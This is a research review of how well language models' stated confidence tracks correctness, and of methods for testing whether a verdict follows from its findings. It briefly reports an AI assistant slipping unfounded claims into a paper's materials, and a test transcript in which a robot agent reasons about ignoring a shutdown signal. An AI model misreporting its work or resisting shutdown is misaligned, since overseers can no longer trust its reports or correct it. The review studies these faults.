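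This is an unusually hard test of confidence. The model made its forecasts before doing the work, when it had no finished argument to check. Selecting problems with high estimates also favours overconfidence, since many of those estimates will be too high.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, measured the confidence that models stated in their finished answers. Six models, including GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, each answered 41 questions three times by searching a folder of synthetic finance and insurance documents. When the folder held only relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers, and 82.9% of them were right. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol stated less than 90% confidence in only five answers, four of which were wrong. These lower figures were informative, but they were so rare that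 the model still gave 22 other wrong answers with at least 90% confidence.

Fable 5 used more of the confidence scale. With the irrelevant documents present, its answers at 90% or above were right 88.9% of the time, and those at 80% to 89% were right 65.4% of the time. Only one of its six answers below 60% was right. Its overall accuracy was 77.9%, almost the same as GPT-5.6-sol's 78.9%, but its stated confidence would have been much more useful to a user deciding which answers to check.

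### Confidence in a verdict on other work

*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, as graders. Each model read a student's answer to a science question, decided whether it met one item from a marking scheme, and rated its confidence from 1 to 10. For the four large models, stated confidence was better calibrated than two other measures of confidence. Its expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) averaged 0.142, against 0.221 for agreement among five samples and 0.242 for the probability of the "yes" or "no" token.

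Stated confidence was therefore the best calibrated of the three measures, but it was not good at picking out wrong grades. Its average AUROC for the large models was between 0.61 and 0.64, depending on the dataset, and token probability did slightly better on two of the three datasets. Agreement was limited because all five samples gave the same verdict in 89.5% of cases. In the best run, a school that tolerated 5% errors could have accepted only 19.5% of the grades without human review. Reasoning effort made almost no difference to calibration, with GPT-OSS-120B's ECE changing by at most 0.009 between its low, medium and high settings.

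*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, most of them from 2025, as *LLM judges*, which are language models that grade or compare outputs. The judges had to choose the better answer in each of JudgeBench's 350 pairs, where one answer is correct and the other is subtly wrong. Qwen3-235B-A22B had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy), at 11.8%, and was right 77.4% of the time. GPT-4o had an ECE of 39.3% and was right 49.7% of the time, which is no better than chance.

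Some of the worst results may overstate how overconfident the weakest judges are. Mistral-Nemo's accuracy was 20.3% on a choice between two options, so the scoring probably counted something besides ordinary wrong choices as errors, perhaps ties or unreadable replies. But poor calibration is not confined to the weakest judges, since Claude Sonnet 4 was right 64.3% of the time and still had an ECE of 18.0%.

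In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models matched written answers to the ages of the people who wrote them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4 stated a confidence of about 88 out of 100 nearly every time. The models' average confidences ranged from 62.4 to 88.3, so a stated confidence was a much better clue to which model gave it than to whether the answer was right.

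### Confidence in individual claims

The most relevant evidence for code reviews and proof checks would come from outputs that state a confidence for each claim. The biography test by Meyer and colleagues comes closest. Of the 100 claims that DeepSeek Flash wrote, Wikipedia supported 83, contradicted five and did not settle the other 12.

On the 88 settled claims, confidence had an AUROC of 0.884, although the model gave one of the five false claims a confidence of at least 90%. Mean confidence on the settled claims was about 91% and accuracy was 94%, so the model was, if anything, slightly underconfident. But if all 12 unsettled claims were false, accuracy across all 100 claims would be only 83%, and the model would almost certainly look overconfident. With so few known errors, the test provides some evidence that confidence can separate true claims from false ones, but very little evidence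 about calibration.

It also differs from a review because DeepSeek was recalling facts about people and could pick the five it was surest of. A reviewer has to analyse the code or proof it is given, including the difficult parts.

Evidence on longer outputs from the newest models is thin. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) attaches a confidence to every claim in a long answer, but as part of a training method. Sánchez describes one incident from September 2026, when Fable 5 was helping to prepare the paper. The model presented accurate tables of results together with three unfounded statements about the paper and its files, with no obvious difference in tone. One incident can't show how often this happens, but it does show why a single confidence figure for a whole report can mislead, since the tables and the unfounded statements would have needed very different figures.

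### When stated confidence has been informative

The comparison with a model that always states its own accuracy can be made for any study that reports both accuracy and a Brier score. The last column of the table below gives the Brier score such a model would get. Confidence taken at face value was useful if the study's Brier score is lower than that.

| Study | Task | Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score if it always stated its accuracy |
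|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | Trivia | DeepSeek Flash | 90.9% | 0.042 | 0.083 |
| Meyer and colleagues | Trivia | Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.9% | 0.049 | 0.074 |
| ffrench-Constant and colleagues | Four kinds of short question | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| ffrench-Constant and colleagues | Four kinds of short question | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Tian and colleagues | Choosing the better answer | DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 0.13 | 0.178 |
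| Tian and colleagues | Choosing the better answer | GPT-4o | 49.7% | 0.40 | 0.250 |
| Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues | Grading chemistry answers | GPT-OSS-120B | 75.1% | 0.182 | 0.187 |
| Khaitan and colleagues | Forecasts on open conjectures | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 10.3% | 0.351 | 0.093 |

This standard is hard to meet because nobody knows in advance how accurate a model will be on new work. A model can fail it and still rank its answers usefully, as GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra did with the conjectures. Even so, the table suggests that the type of task only partly explains the differences, since judging pairs of answers produced both a good result and a very poor one. Only two of the 14 judges tested by Tian and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B-A22B, beat the figure in the last column.

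**Model size** usually helps. On ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus models had better Brier scores than Sonnet models released at the same time, and Gemini Pro models beat Flash models of the same generation. A newer model is not necessarily better, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than both Gemini 2.5 models. Among the graders, the average ECE of stated confidence was 0.197 for small models and 0.142 for large ones, but the difference was much smaller on the chemistry answers (0.162 versus 0.150). Size may also change the kind of error. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* cites a finding by Wen and colleagues that small models were overconfident throughout, while larger ones were underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones.

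**Elicitation** can make the same model look well or badly calibrated. In *The Metacognitive Probe*, Oliveira (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash 24 questions with numerical answers and had it rate its confidence from 1 to 10. The ratings tracked correctness fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.55. On 12 other factual questions, with a scale from 0 to 100, the model gave a confidence of 100 eleven times and 95 once, but got only eight answers right. Oliveira changed both the questions and the scale, so this small test can't show which caused the difference. Either way, a team should test confidence with the prompt and the kind of task it will use.

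**The quality of the labels** affects all of these numbers. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in *Humanity's Last Exam* could be wrong. Sánchez found that, with irrelevant documents in the folder, 72% of the six models' wrong answers had a confidence of 80% or more. But the automatic grader had rejected some correct answers over details such as date formats or the abbreviation of "million". Under a provisional corrected grading, there were fewer wrong answers and the share with high confidence fell to about 50%. Every version of the grading that Sánchez tried still left a substantial number of confident wrong answers.

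## What does a stated confidence reflect inside the model?

When a model writes "95%", the number could reflect how likely it estimates the answer is to be right, how ready it is to stand by the answer, or merely that the answer appears in its own part of the conversation. Three studies from 2026 provide evidence on these possibilities, and two of them examined the models' internals as well as their outputs.

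### Reading and changing a model's internal state

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. At each token, every layer of the model produces a list of several thousand numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple formula that predicts something from these numbers, such as whether the model will answer correctly. Researchers fit the probe on questions where they know the outcome and test it on others.

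A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights define a *direction*, and moving the activations along it raises the probe's prediction. *Cosine similarity* measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers *steer* the model by adding a direction to its activations while it runs, then check whether the output changes. They can compare the effect with that of steering along an unrelated direction. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), steering along a learned correctness direction had an effect of 9.1 percentage points, while random and perpendicular directions had effects of less than one point.

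### Will the model stand by its answer?

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) split a task into three separate calls:

1. The model answers a question.
2. It sees the question and its answer again and rates how likely the answer is to be correct, using ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or a number from 0 to 100.
3. It sees the question and answer once more and chooses between giving the answer to a fictitious user and abstaining with "I don't know".

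The first two calls don't mention the third. Kumaran also recorded the probability the model assigned to its chosen option and calibrated it on a separate set of questions. The paper calls this measure calibrated log-probability.

Four models (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) worked through two sets of multiple-choice questions without written reasoning. Option probability separated right from wrong answers better than the models' confidence labels did, with AUROCs of 0.62–0.80 against 0.53–0.65. The labels predicted whether a model would abstain better than whether it was right, by a median of 0.13. For option probability, the difference was 0.02.

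This difference isn't conclusive. If a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below some level, its confidence will predict abstention better than correctness, even if that confidence is purely an estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore predicted stated confidence from option probability and kept only the remainder, which is how far stated confidence was above or below the prediction. Kumaran also predicted option probability from stated confidence and kept that remainder. The table shows the median AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance.

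| What remains of | Predicting correctness | Predicting abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (labels) | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Option probability | 0.69 | 0.63 |

When a model stated more confidence than its option probability would suggest, it was more likely to stick to its answer, but the answer was no more likely to be right. Kumaran interprets stated confidence as mainly a sign of readiness to commit to an answer, although it also contains some information about whether the answer is right.

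This analysis assumes that an option's probability is a good measure of the evidence for that answer. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this assumption. On simple visual tasks, the gap between the model's scores for two options predicted whether its answer was correct, even among images of equal difficulty.

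A model that estimates its chance of being right, but often gets the estimate wrong, could also produce the results in the table. If both its rating and its later decision depended on that estimate, the remainder would again predict abstention and not correctness. The experiment shows that the rating and the decision share something unrelated to correctness, but that could be a readiness to commit or a mistaken estimate of being right.

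Kumaran also looked at Gemma 4's activations immediately after it answered, before it had seen the option to abstain. A linear probe predicted whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. The two probes' directions were almost exactly perpendicular. The decision probe's AUROC was 0.68 at the end of the question, so much of the signal appeared only after the model answered.

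To test for a causal link, Kumaran removed from the direction for stated confidence the part it shared with option probability, then steered Gemma 4 along the remaining direction. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, while steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already abstained on only 15% of questions.

Stated confidence also predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 tests with four reasoning models, by a median of 0.16. But the analysis of remainders is weaker for these models, because the probability of the final option is less informative about the evidence after a long chain of reasoning. In four of the seven tests that allowed a comparison, stated confidence predicted correctness better than this probability did.

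In an earlier study, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) took Gemma 3 27B's activations at the line break after a low-confidence answer and inserted them at the same point after a high-confidence answer. The stated confidence fell, even though the text of the question and answer had not changed. Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained 10%. The request for a rating came later in the prompt, so the model had formed some assessment of its answer before it was asked for one.

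### An internal signal that the stated number misses

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue that models contain good information about their own accuracy but don't use it when they state a confidence. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, all small open-weight models.

In one study, researchers had a model answer each question 50 times and recorded how often it was right. They fitted a linear probe to predict this accuracy from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer. For the base version of Qwen2.5 7B (the model before instruction tuning), the probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80 across groups of questions. In a separate prompt, they asked the model how confident it was that it could solve the problem, without letting it try, and fitted a second probe to predict the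 confidence it stated. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was below 0.04 at every layer.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are usually almost perpendicular, so a value this low means the two probes had almost nothing in common. But the result depends on the method used to calculate the directions. Miao and Ungar also subtracted the average activations for low-confidence cases from those for high-confidence cases, and did the same for accuracy. These directions had a similarity of up to 0.26 when the prompt asked only for confidence, but as low as −0.63 when it asked for both a confidence and a solution.

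Miao and Ungar attribute the negative value to reasoning that interferes with the confidence signal. But their joint prompt asks for the confidence first, so the model had not written any of its solution when it stated its confidence. The instruction to do both tasks may have caused the negative value instead.

One steering experiment used 11 versions of the confidence prompt to get high and low ratings on the same questions, then calculated the difference in activations between the high and low ratings. Adding this direction to Llama's activations raised its mean confidence on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 45.3% to 85.8%, while subtracting it lowered the mean to 18.2%.

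For each question, the researchers then used the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of being right, and applied the amount of steering that would, on average, make the model state that estimate. Expected calibration error (ECE) on MATH fell from 14.9% to 3.7% for Llama, from 35.1% to 3.3% for Mistral and from 36.0% to 10.7% for Qwen.

These are large improvements, but the probe supplied the target for the steering, so anyone with access to the activations could read the probe's estimate directly. The result shows that the probe worked on these maths problems and that steering can control the stated confidence. It doesn't show that a model can detect a mistake in an answer it has already given, because the model stated its confidence without solving the problem.

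Other studies found much weaker internal signals of correctness. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a probe predicted correctness from Gemma 3 27B's activations just before its answer, with an AUROC of only 0.59. One possible reason for the difference is that MATH mixes easy and very hard problems, so a probe can do well by recognising which problems are hard.

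Ghosh and colleagues provide some evidence for this concern. Their probes predicted whether a model's sampled answers would disagree with one another. In 9 of 11 tests of factual recall, a classifier given only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at the earliest layer where the probe worked. On reasoning problems, the probe usually did better. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), which describes training reasoning models to state a probe's score, also cites evidence that fixed probes generalise poorly.

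### The same answer in the model's own turn

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tests whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. Chat software marks each part of a conversation as coming from the user or the assistant. In one version of the test, the user asks a multiple-choice question, the assistant's turn contains an answer such as "B", and the user asks how confident the model is in it. In the other version, the user's message contains both the question and "B".

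The researchers did this for all four options of each question in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The "assistant's" answers were therefore often ones that the model would not have chosen. Across six open-weight models, average confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn:

- by 18.1 percentage points when the model stated a percentage
- by 26.8 points when it chose one of seven labels
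- by 15.8 points when the researchers measured the probability it assigned to the answer being true.

The effect on stated percentages ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35.4 for Qwen3 30B, and was 11.2 for GPT-5.2. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, the effect averaged 10.1 points but was less than two points for three of the six models.

Only one option can be right, so the confidences for the four options should add up to 100%. They added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the answer was in the assistant's turn, and between 135% and 243% when it was in the user's. Moving the answer to the user's message reduced overconfidence but did not remove it. It also lowered the average ECE for stated percentages from 0.608 to 0.429. As with the critical prompts that Mei and colleagues tested, some of this gain may come from lower confidence on every answer,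 and the paper does not report AUROC.

Authorship may not explain the whole effect, because the wording also changed slightly between versions, from "your answer" to "the answer", and the answer appeared at a different point in the conversation.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a related effect on error correction, including in multi-step maths solutions. Tsui put the same error in either the user's message or the model's own turn and let the model continue. On average, 14 open-weight models without reasoning training reached the right answer 64.5% less often when the error was in their own turn. In two models with 7–8 billion parameters, Tsui also found a direction that distinguished the two placements. Steering along it made the models correct more of the errors in their own turn.

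However, most of these errors were not the models' own. When Tsui presented the models' own mistakes as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Changing the apparent author of an answer may therefore do little to help a model catch the mistakes it makes naturally.

### Do the three accounts fit together?

The accounts are largely compatible because they describe confidence at different times. Miao and Ungar asked for confidence before the model had answered, while Kumaran and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about an answer that was already in the prompt. A model could have some information about a question's difficulty, assess the answer separately once there is one, and rate that answer more highly if it appears to be its own. No single experiment here tests the whole sequence.

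Some evidence links the own-answer effect to commitment. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then let it choose again, in most cases after advice from a fictitious second model. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when that answer was shown.

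But telling a model that it wrote an argument can also make it abandon its answer. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven models counterarguments to their answers, sometimes telling them that they had written the counterargument in an earlier session. All seven switched answers more often when told this, by an average of 7.1 percentage points. Models may give more weight to text that appears to be theirs, whichever answer it supports.

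Kumaran's prompts describe the answer as the model's own but place it in the user's message. It would be useful to move the answer to the assistant's turn and see whether the internal signal for the later decision gets stronger. If the signal did get stronger, the own-answer effect would probably work at least partly through commitment.

The accounts disagree about how much a better readout of internal signals could achieve. If Miao and Ungar's results hold widely, models already contain most of what they need to state an accurate confidence. Kumaran's correctness probe, with an AUROC of 0.66, would still miss many wrong answers. The two studies used different models and questions and probed at different moments, so both could be right about their own settings.

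### From short answers to long analyses

The internal evidence comes from open-weight models, mostly Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Researchers had only the outputs and, in some cases, token probabilities for GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. It is unknown whether the internal results hold for the largest commercial models.

Nearly all the tasks were also short questions with one checkable answer. A code review has no single point just after the answer, because its findings may run over several pages before the verdict. One result suggests that this difference matters. When Kumaran and colleagues extended their study of how models compute confidence to Magistral Small, a reasoning model, disrupting the activations just after the answer had little effect, because information about confidence was also spread through the reasoning. In a long review, the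 stated confidence could depend on many findings or mainly on the last few paragraphs.

The own-answer effect would be easy to test on a long review. In the payments example, the findings, verdict and 95% all appear in the assistant's turn, where Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found higher confidence. A developer could paste the review into a new conversation as the user's text and ask for the confidence again. A developer could also test the commitment account. If the 95% mainly reflects commitment, it should be a better predictor of whether the model repeats "meets the requirement" when asked again than of whether the function works.

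## How can one test whether a verdict follows from the findings?

The table lists the four main ways to test whether a verdict follows from the findings. The first three work on saved outputs, but the last requires running the model again.

| Method | Input | Procedure | Output | Common failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor model | Findings and verdict | A second model judges whether the findings support the verdict | A label | It judges the work instead of the review, or misses a mismatch |
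| Recomputation | Findings in fixed fields, a verdict and a rule | A program applies the rule to the findings | Match or mismatch | The fields or the rule leave out something important |
| Prediction | Findings only | A reader predicts the verdict | Accuracy compared with a baseline | The findings give the verdict away, or the reader solves the task without them |
| Editing | The original task and edited findings | The model gives a new verdict | Share of verdicts that change as the rule implies | The model goes back to the task and ignores the edit |

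### Asking an auditor model

Jin and Chen used GPT-4o as an auditor to label the verdict and explanation in each code review "consistent", "contradiction" or "unclear", without judging the code. For each contradiction, it also recorded whether a YES came with an explanation that criticises the code or a NO came with one that approves of it. The payments review, with its three defects and its verdict of "meets the requirement", would be a YES with a critical explanation. The direction matters because a mistaken YES lets defective code through, while a mistaken NO blocks working code. Jin and Chen also asked for brief evidence with each label so that a person could check it. Their totals combine contradictions with unclear cases, although a vague explanation is a different problem from one that contradicts the verdict.

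An auditor can also work with a more explicit rule. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, studied LLM judges that decide whether an answer to a medical or scientific question meets one item in a marking scheme. Each judge gives a verdict and a written critique. The auditor, GPT-OSS-120B, accepts a "true" verdict only if the critique supports every required part of the item. It accepts a "false" verdict if the critique identifies at least one part that is missing, contradicted or insufficient. A critique that is too vague to support its verdict counts as inconsistent. The consistency score is then:

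consistency = judgements the auditor accepts ÷ judgements successfully audited

Suppose the item is "advises rest and plenty of fluids", the critique mentions only that the answer advises rest, and the verdict is "true". The verdict fails under the rule of Zhang and colleagues because the critique supports only half of the item. An auditor looking for contradictions might accept the verdict, since nothing in the critique contradicts it.

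Some items describe bad behaviour, such as "is overly verbose". The correct verdict on a concise answer is then "false", and an auditor that reads "false" as criticism would flag a sound critique. When judges give scores from 0 to 10, the prompt tells the auditor to allow small differences and not to object merely because it would have graded the answer differently. The auditor needs this warning because it also sees the original answer and could easily start grading it again. Jin and Chen avoided most of this risk by showing their auditor only the verdict and the explanation.

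Santano's scanner for saved transcripts goes through a fixed list of checks and stops at the first that applies:

1. The answer is missing or empty: *not applicable*.
2. The reasoning does not engage with the question: *absent reasoning*.
3. The reasoning argues for incompatible positions: *contradictory reasoning*.
4. The reasoning is incoherent but contains no explicit contradiction: *apparent confusion*.
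5. The reasoning clearly reaches one conclusion and the answer commits to another: *reasoning reversal*.
6. The reasoning raises specific considerations that the answer ignores: *reasoning abandonment*.
7. The reasoning is too thin to have plausibly produced the answer: *perfunctory reasoning*.
8. None of these applies: *consistent*.

The fixed order is meant to stop the scanner from defaulting to a familiar subtype such as reversal. In one test case of reversal, a simulated warehouse robot concludes in its reasoning that it should ignore a shutdown signal and keep sorting packages, but its answer accepts the shutdown. The payments review would also be a reversal if it listed the defects, concluded that the function fails, and then gave the verdict "meets the requirement". If it gave that verdict without ever concluding that the function fails, it would be abandonment.

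Of the six subtypes of inconsistency, only reversal and abandonment directly concern a verdict that departs from the findings. Contradictory reasoning and apparent confusion are faults within the reasoning, while absent and perfunctory reasoning concern how much reasoning there is. Labelling reasoning as perfunctory also comes close to making a claim about what produced the answer, which the text alone cannot establish. An inconsistency rate from this scanner is therefore comparable with one from Jin and Chen's auditor only if the subtypes are reported separately.

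Some of the scanner's labels are debatable. When gpt-oss-120b had to advise on drilling that might kill unknown organisms, it considered in its reasoning whether to add general remarks about ethics, decided on a brief refusal, and then gave one. The scanner labeled this abandonment, with high confidence, because the answer lacked the general remarks. In another case, it reported absent reasoning for a transcript that contained no reasoning text. Some providers return only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none unless the user asks for it, so a missing trace may come from the settings rather than the model.

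An auditor may also grade explanations from its own model family more favourably than others, as Mahmud's results suggest. In Jin and Chen's study, GPT-4o audited explanations from five reviewers, including itself. Using an auditor from a different family is a simple precaution.

### Recomputing the verdict with a program

If the findings are in a *structured record*, meaning fixed fields that a program can read, the program can apply the aggregation rule itself. Radiology offers a simple example because its reports usually have a findings section, which describes what is visible in the image, and an impression, which gives the diagnosis. Du, Yang and Li (2025), in *RadHiera*, used a classifier to extract the diagnoses present in each section. A report passes if every diagnosis in the impression also appears in the findings:

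impression diagnoses ⊆ findings diagnoses

If the findings mention an enlarged heart and fluid around a lung, an impression of "enlarged heart" passes, but an impression of "enlarged heart and pneumonia" fails. Du and colleagues' consistency score is the share of reports that pass. They also use the rule as a reward in training.

The rule detects diagnoses that the findings don't support, but not diagnoses that the impression omits. If the findings describe a collapsed lung and the impression names no diagnosis, the report passes, because an empty set is a subset of every set. A classifier with a separate label for "no finding" could catch some of these cases. An equivalent rule for code review would accept the payments review, because its verdict adds no defect that is missing from the findings. The rule can also reject a legitimate inference, such as an impression of pneumonia based on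 a description of cloudy lung tissue. And if the labels record only the name of a condition, a report can place it in the left lung in one section and the right lung in the other and still pass.

For accept-or-reject verdicts, a rule that works in both directions is better. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, use one in VERA, a system that audits models' explanations of security vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. The model has to fill in a record with four blocks:

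- the variables and memory operations involved
- a trace of how each piece of memory changes state along each path through the code
- an assessment of each type of vulnerability
- a verdict of vulnerable or safe.

VERA then checks the record in eight stages.

| Stage | What it checks | Checked by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The listed variables, operations and starting states match the code | Program |
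| 2 | No claim depends on an assumption from outside the code | LLM |
| 3 | The trace uses only paths that the record has declared | Program |
| 4 | No evidence comes from code that can never run | Program |
| 5 | The trace leaves out no listed operation on a variable it follows | Program |
| 6 | State changes match the operations in the code and their order | Program |
| 7 | Different names for the same memory have the same state | LLM |
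| 8 | The verdict, the assessments and the trace agree | Program and LLM |

Stage 8 tests whether the verdict follows from the findings. A program checks that the verdict is "vulnerable" if the record identifies any vulnerability and "safe" otherwise. It also checks that the trace contains the events each vulnerability requires. For a "use-after-free" error, for example, the trace must show memory being released and then used. An LLM checks whether the written justification agrees with the trace.

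The other stages mostly compare the record with the code, so a record can fail them even when its verdict follows from its findings. In Hu and colleagues' main example, the model relies on an out-of-date comment and records that a function releases a piece of memory. It then reports the next use of that memory as a use-after-free error. The code does contain such an error, but the memory is actually released and misused several lines later. Stages 1, 2 and 6 all find faults in this record, although the verdict is right and follows from what the model recorded. A serious failure at any stage triggers VERA's overall rating of "major errors", so that rating isn't a count of inconsistent verdicts.

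Numerical scores can be checked in a similar way. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) describes an audit of explanations for a predicted value. The baseline, the stated contributions and a residual must add up to the prediction, and every number in the prose must be traceable to that sum. The size of the residual is worth checking separately, because with a large residual the sum could balance even if the stated contributions explained very little.

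A program gives the same result every time, but it can only check what the model puts in the fields. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that VERA has fewer chances to find an error when a model records fewer claims. Some models also can't follow the format reliably. Nemotron 3 Nano failed to produce a usable record in about a quarter of its attempts, while the other five models they tested succeeded at least 97% of the time. Results that exclude unusable records don't cover all of a model's outputs.

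### Predicting the verdict from the findings

If a verdict follows from the findings, someone who knows the rule and reads only the findings should be able to predict it. To test the payments review this way, a tester would remove the code, the verdict, the confidence and any sentence that gives the verdict away, such as "the function therefore passes". A reader who knows that any breach means rejection would predict "does not meet", and the mismatch with the actual verdict would show that the verdict does not follow from the findings. The reader should also be able to answer "cannot tell", because the findings may support neither verdict, which is also a problem.

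Published tests usually require more than this. They measure *simulatability*, which *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) defines as how much an explanation helps an observer predict a model's behaviour on inputs the observer has not seen. Earlier studies used people or specially trained models as observers, and recent studies often use an LLM. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), GPT-5-mini predicted how another model would answer altered versions of a question, with and without that model's explanation. The score was how much the explanation improved the predictions. Rewriting the evidence as fluent prose brought only very small improvements.

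The baseline without an explanation is essential because a reader can often predict the answer without one. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that LLM readers can bypass the explanation. In one of its comparisons, a small model's written rationales did not reliably help any of three LLM readers beat a matched baseline. A reader of code reviews who can see the code can also bypass the review, so the tester should hide the code. Baselines also account for lopsided verdicts. If a model rejects 90% of the code it reviews, a reader can predict 90% of its verdicts by always guessing "reject".

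Accuracy over all questions can also rise merely because a model guesses more often. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) let GPT-4.1 decline to guess. In one condition, GPT-3.5's explanations raised GPT-4.1's accuracy over all questions from 44.5% to 58.6%. Most of this improvement came from more frequent guessing, which rose from 60.7% to 76.4% of the time, while the share of guesses that were right rose only from 73.3% to 76.8%. In another condition, the explanations made GPT-4.1 guess more often, but its guesses became slightly less accurate.

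### Changing a finding

The remaining method is to edit the findings and ask the model for a new verdict. The aggregation rule determines what that verdict should be. If any breach means rejection, deleting one of three breaches from the payments review should not change the verdict, but deleting all three should reverse it, provided the review contains no other grounds for rejection.

Tests that remove one step at a time can miss findings that support a verdict. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a test in which Afolabi and colleagues redacted individual steps from models' reasoning on multiple-choice medical questions. They counted a step as causal only if removing it changed the answer. If a model rejected a payments function because of three breaches, none of them would count as causal by that standard, because the other two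 would still justify the rejection.

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, combined editing with recomputation. They chose four tasks in which a program can work out the correct verdict from intermediate findings. In one, the model marks six to eight items about a student's chemistry answer as true or false and then gives a grade, which should equal the sum of the weights for the true items. In another, it follows the variables in a short Python function step by step and then states the output. The researchers first checked whether each verdict matched the model's own findings. They then corrected findings that were wrong, or corrupted findings that were right, and asked for a new verdict. Their stricter score requires a match both before and after the edit:

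strict score = cases that match before and after the edit ÷ all cases

They ran 12 open-weight models of 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, without extended reasoning. On three of the four tasks, the strict score was on average 18 to 23 percentage points lower than the share of verdicts that matched before the edit. The drop can vary widely by task. Qwen3-235B's verdict matched the findings 83% of the time both before and after the edit on the chemistry grades, but its share fell from 74% to 17% on the Python functions.

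The low figure on the Python functions may partly reflect sensible behaviour. The model could still see the function, so if someone had corrupted a step in the trace, it made sense to ignore the trace and work out the real output. A reviewer should not reject working code just because someone has inserted a false finding into its notes. But this can't be the whole explanation, because most models followed corrupted findings more reliably than corrected ones, and a model that simply went back to the evidence should do the opposite. The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because the corrections apply only to cases where the model had made a mistake, and those are probably harder.

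Some failures may also be arithmetic errors. When Somov and colleagues let the models pass their findings to a tool that calculated the verdict, the failure to follow edits largely disappeared. This is a good reason to let a program produce the verdict when a pipeline has a clear rule for combining findings.

Editing the findings can show whether a later verdict depends on them, so this method comes closer to testing faithfulness than the other three. It doesn't show whether the findings shaped the original verdict, because the model is responding to a new prompt.

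### Checking the probabilities

If a model states a confidence for each finding and for the verdict, probability theory limits which combinations are consistent. Suppose a review lists five findings with 90% confidence in each. If no two findings are ever wrong together, the five 10% chances of error add up, and the chance that all five are right is 50%. If the errors are independent, it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If the findings are always wrong together, it is 90%. A stated confidence of 95% that the whole list is right is therefore inconsistent with the confidence in each finding, however the errors are related.

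For n findings with confidences p₁ to pₙ, the limits are:

max(0, Σp − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all are right) ≤ smallest p

largest p ≤ P(at least one is right) ≤ min(1, Σp)

| Findings at 90% each | Lowest chance that all are right | If independent | Highest chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 10 | 0% | 35% | 90% |

The limit on confidence in a verdict depends on the rule for combining the findings. A proof is valid only if every step is, so a model that gives each of five steps a 90% chance of being valid can't coherently state 95% confidence that the proof is valid. A function fails its requirement if it has even one breach. If the model gives each of five possible breaches a 90% chance of being real, the chance of failure is at least 90%, so the model can coherently state 95% confidence in "does not meet" but at most 10% in "meets".

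This check takes almost no compute, and a program can run it on any structured record that includes confidences. Each confidence must be about whether the finding is a defect. If a model is 90% sure that line 7 drops the cents but unsure whether the requirement forbids this, the limits do not apply to the verdict. The check should also allow a small tolerance for rounding. It does not account for defects the review has missed, so five findings set a minimum for the chance that the function is defective but no useful maximum. A model can also pass the check with inaccurate confidences, since they can be consistent with one another and still be badly calibrated.

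### Testing the auditor

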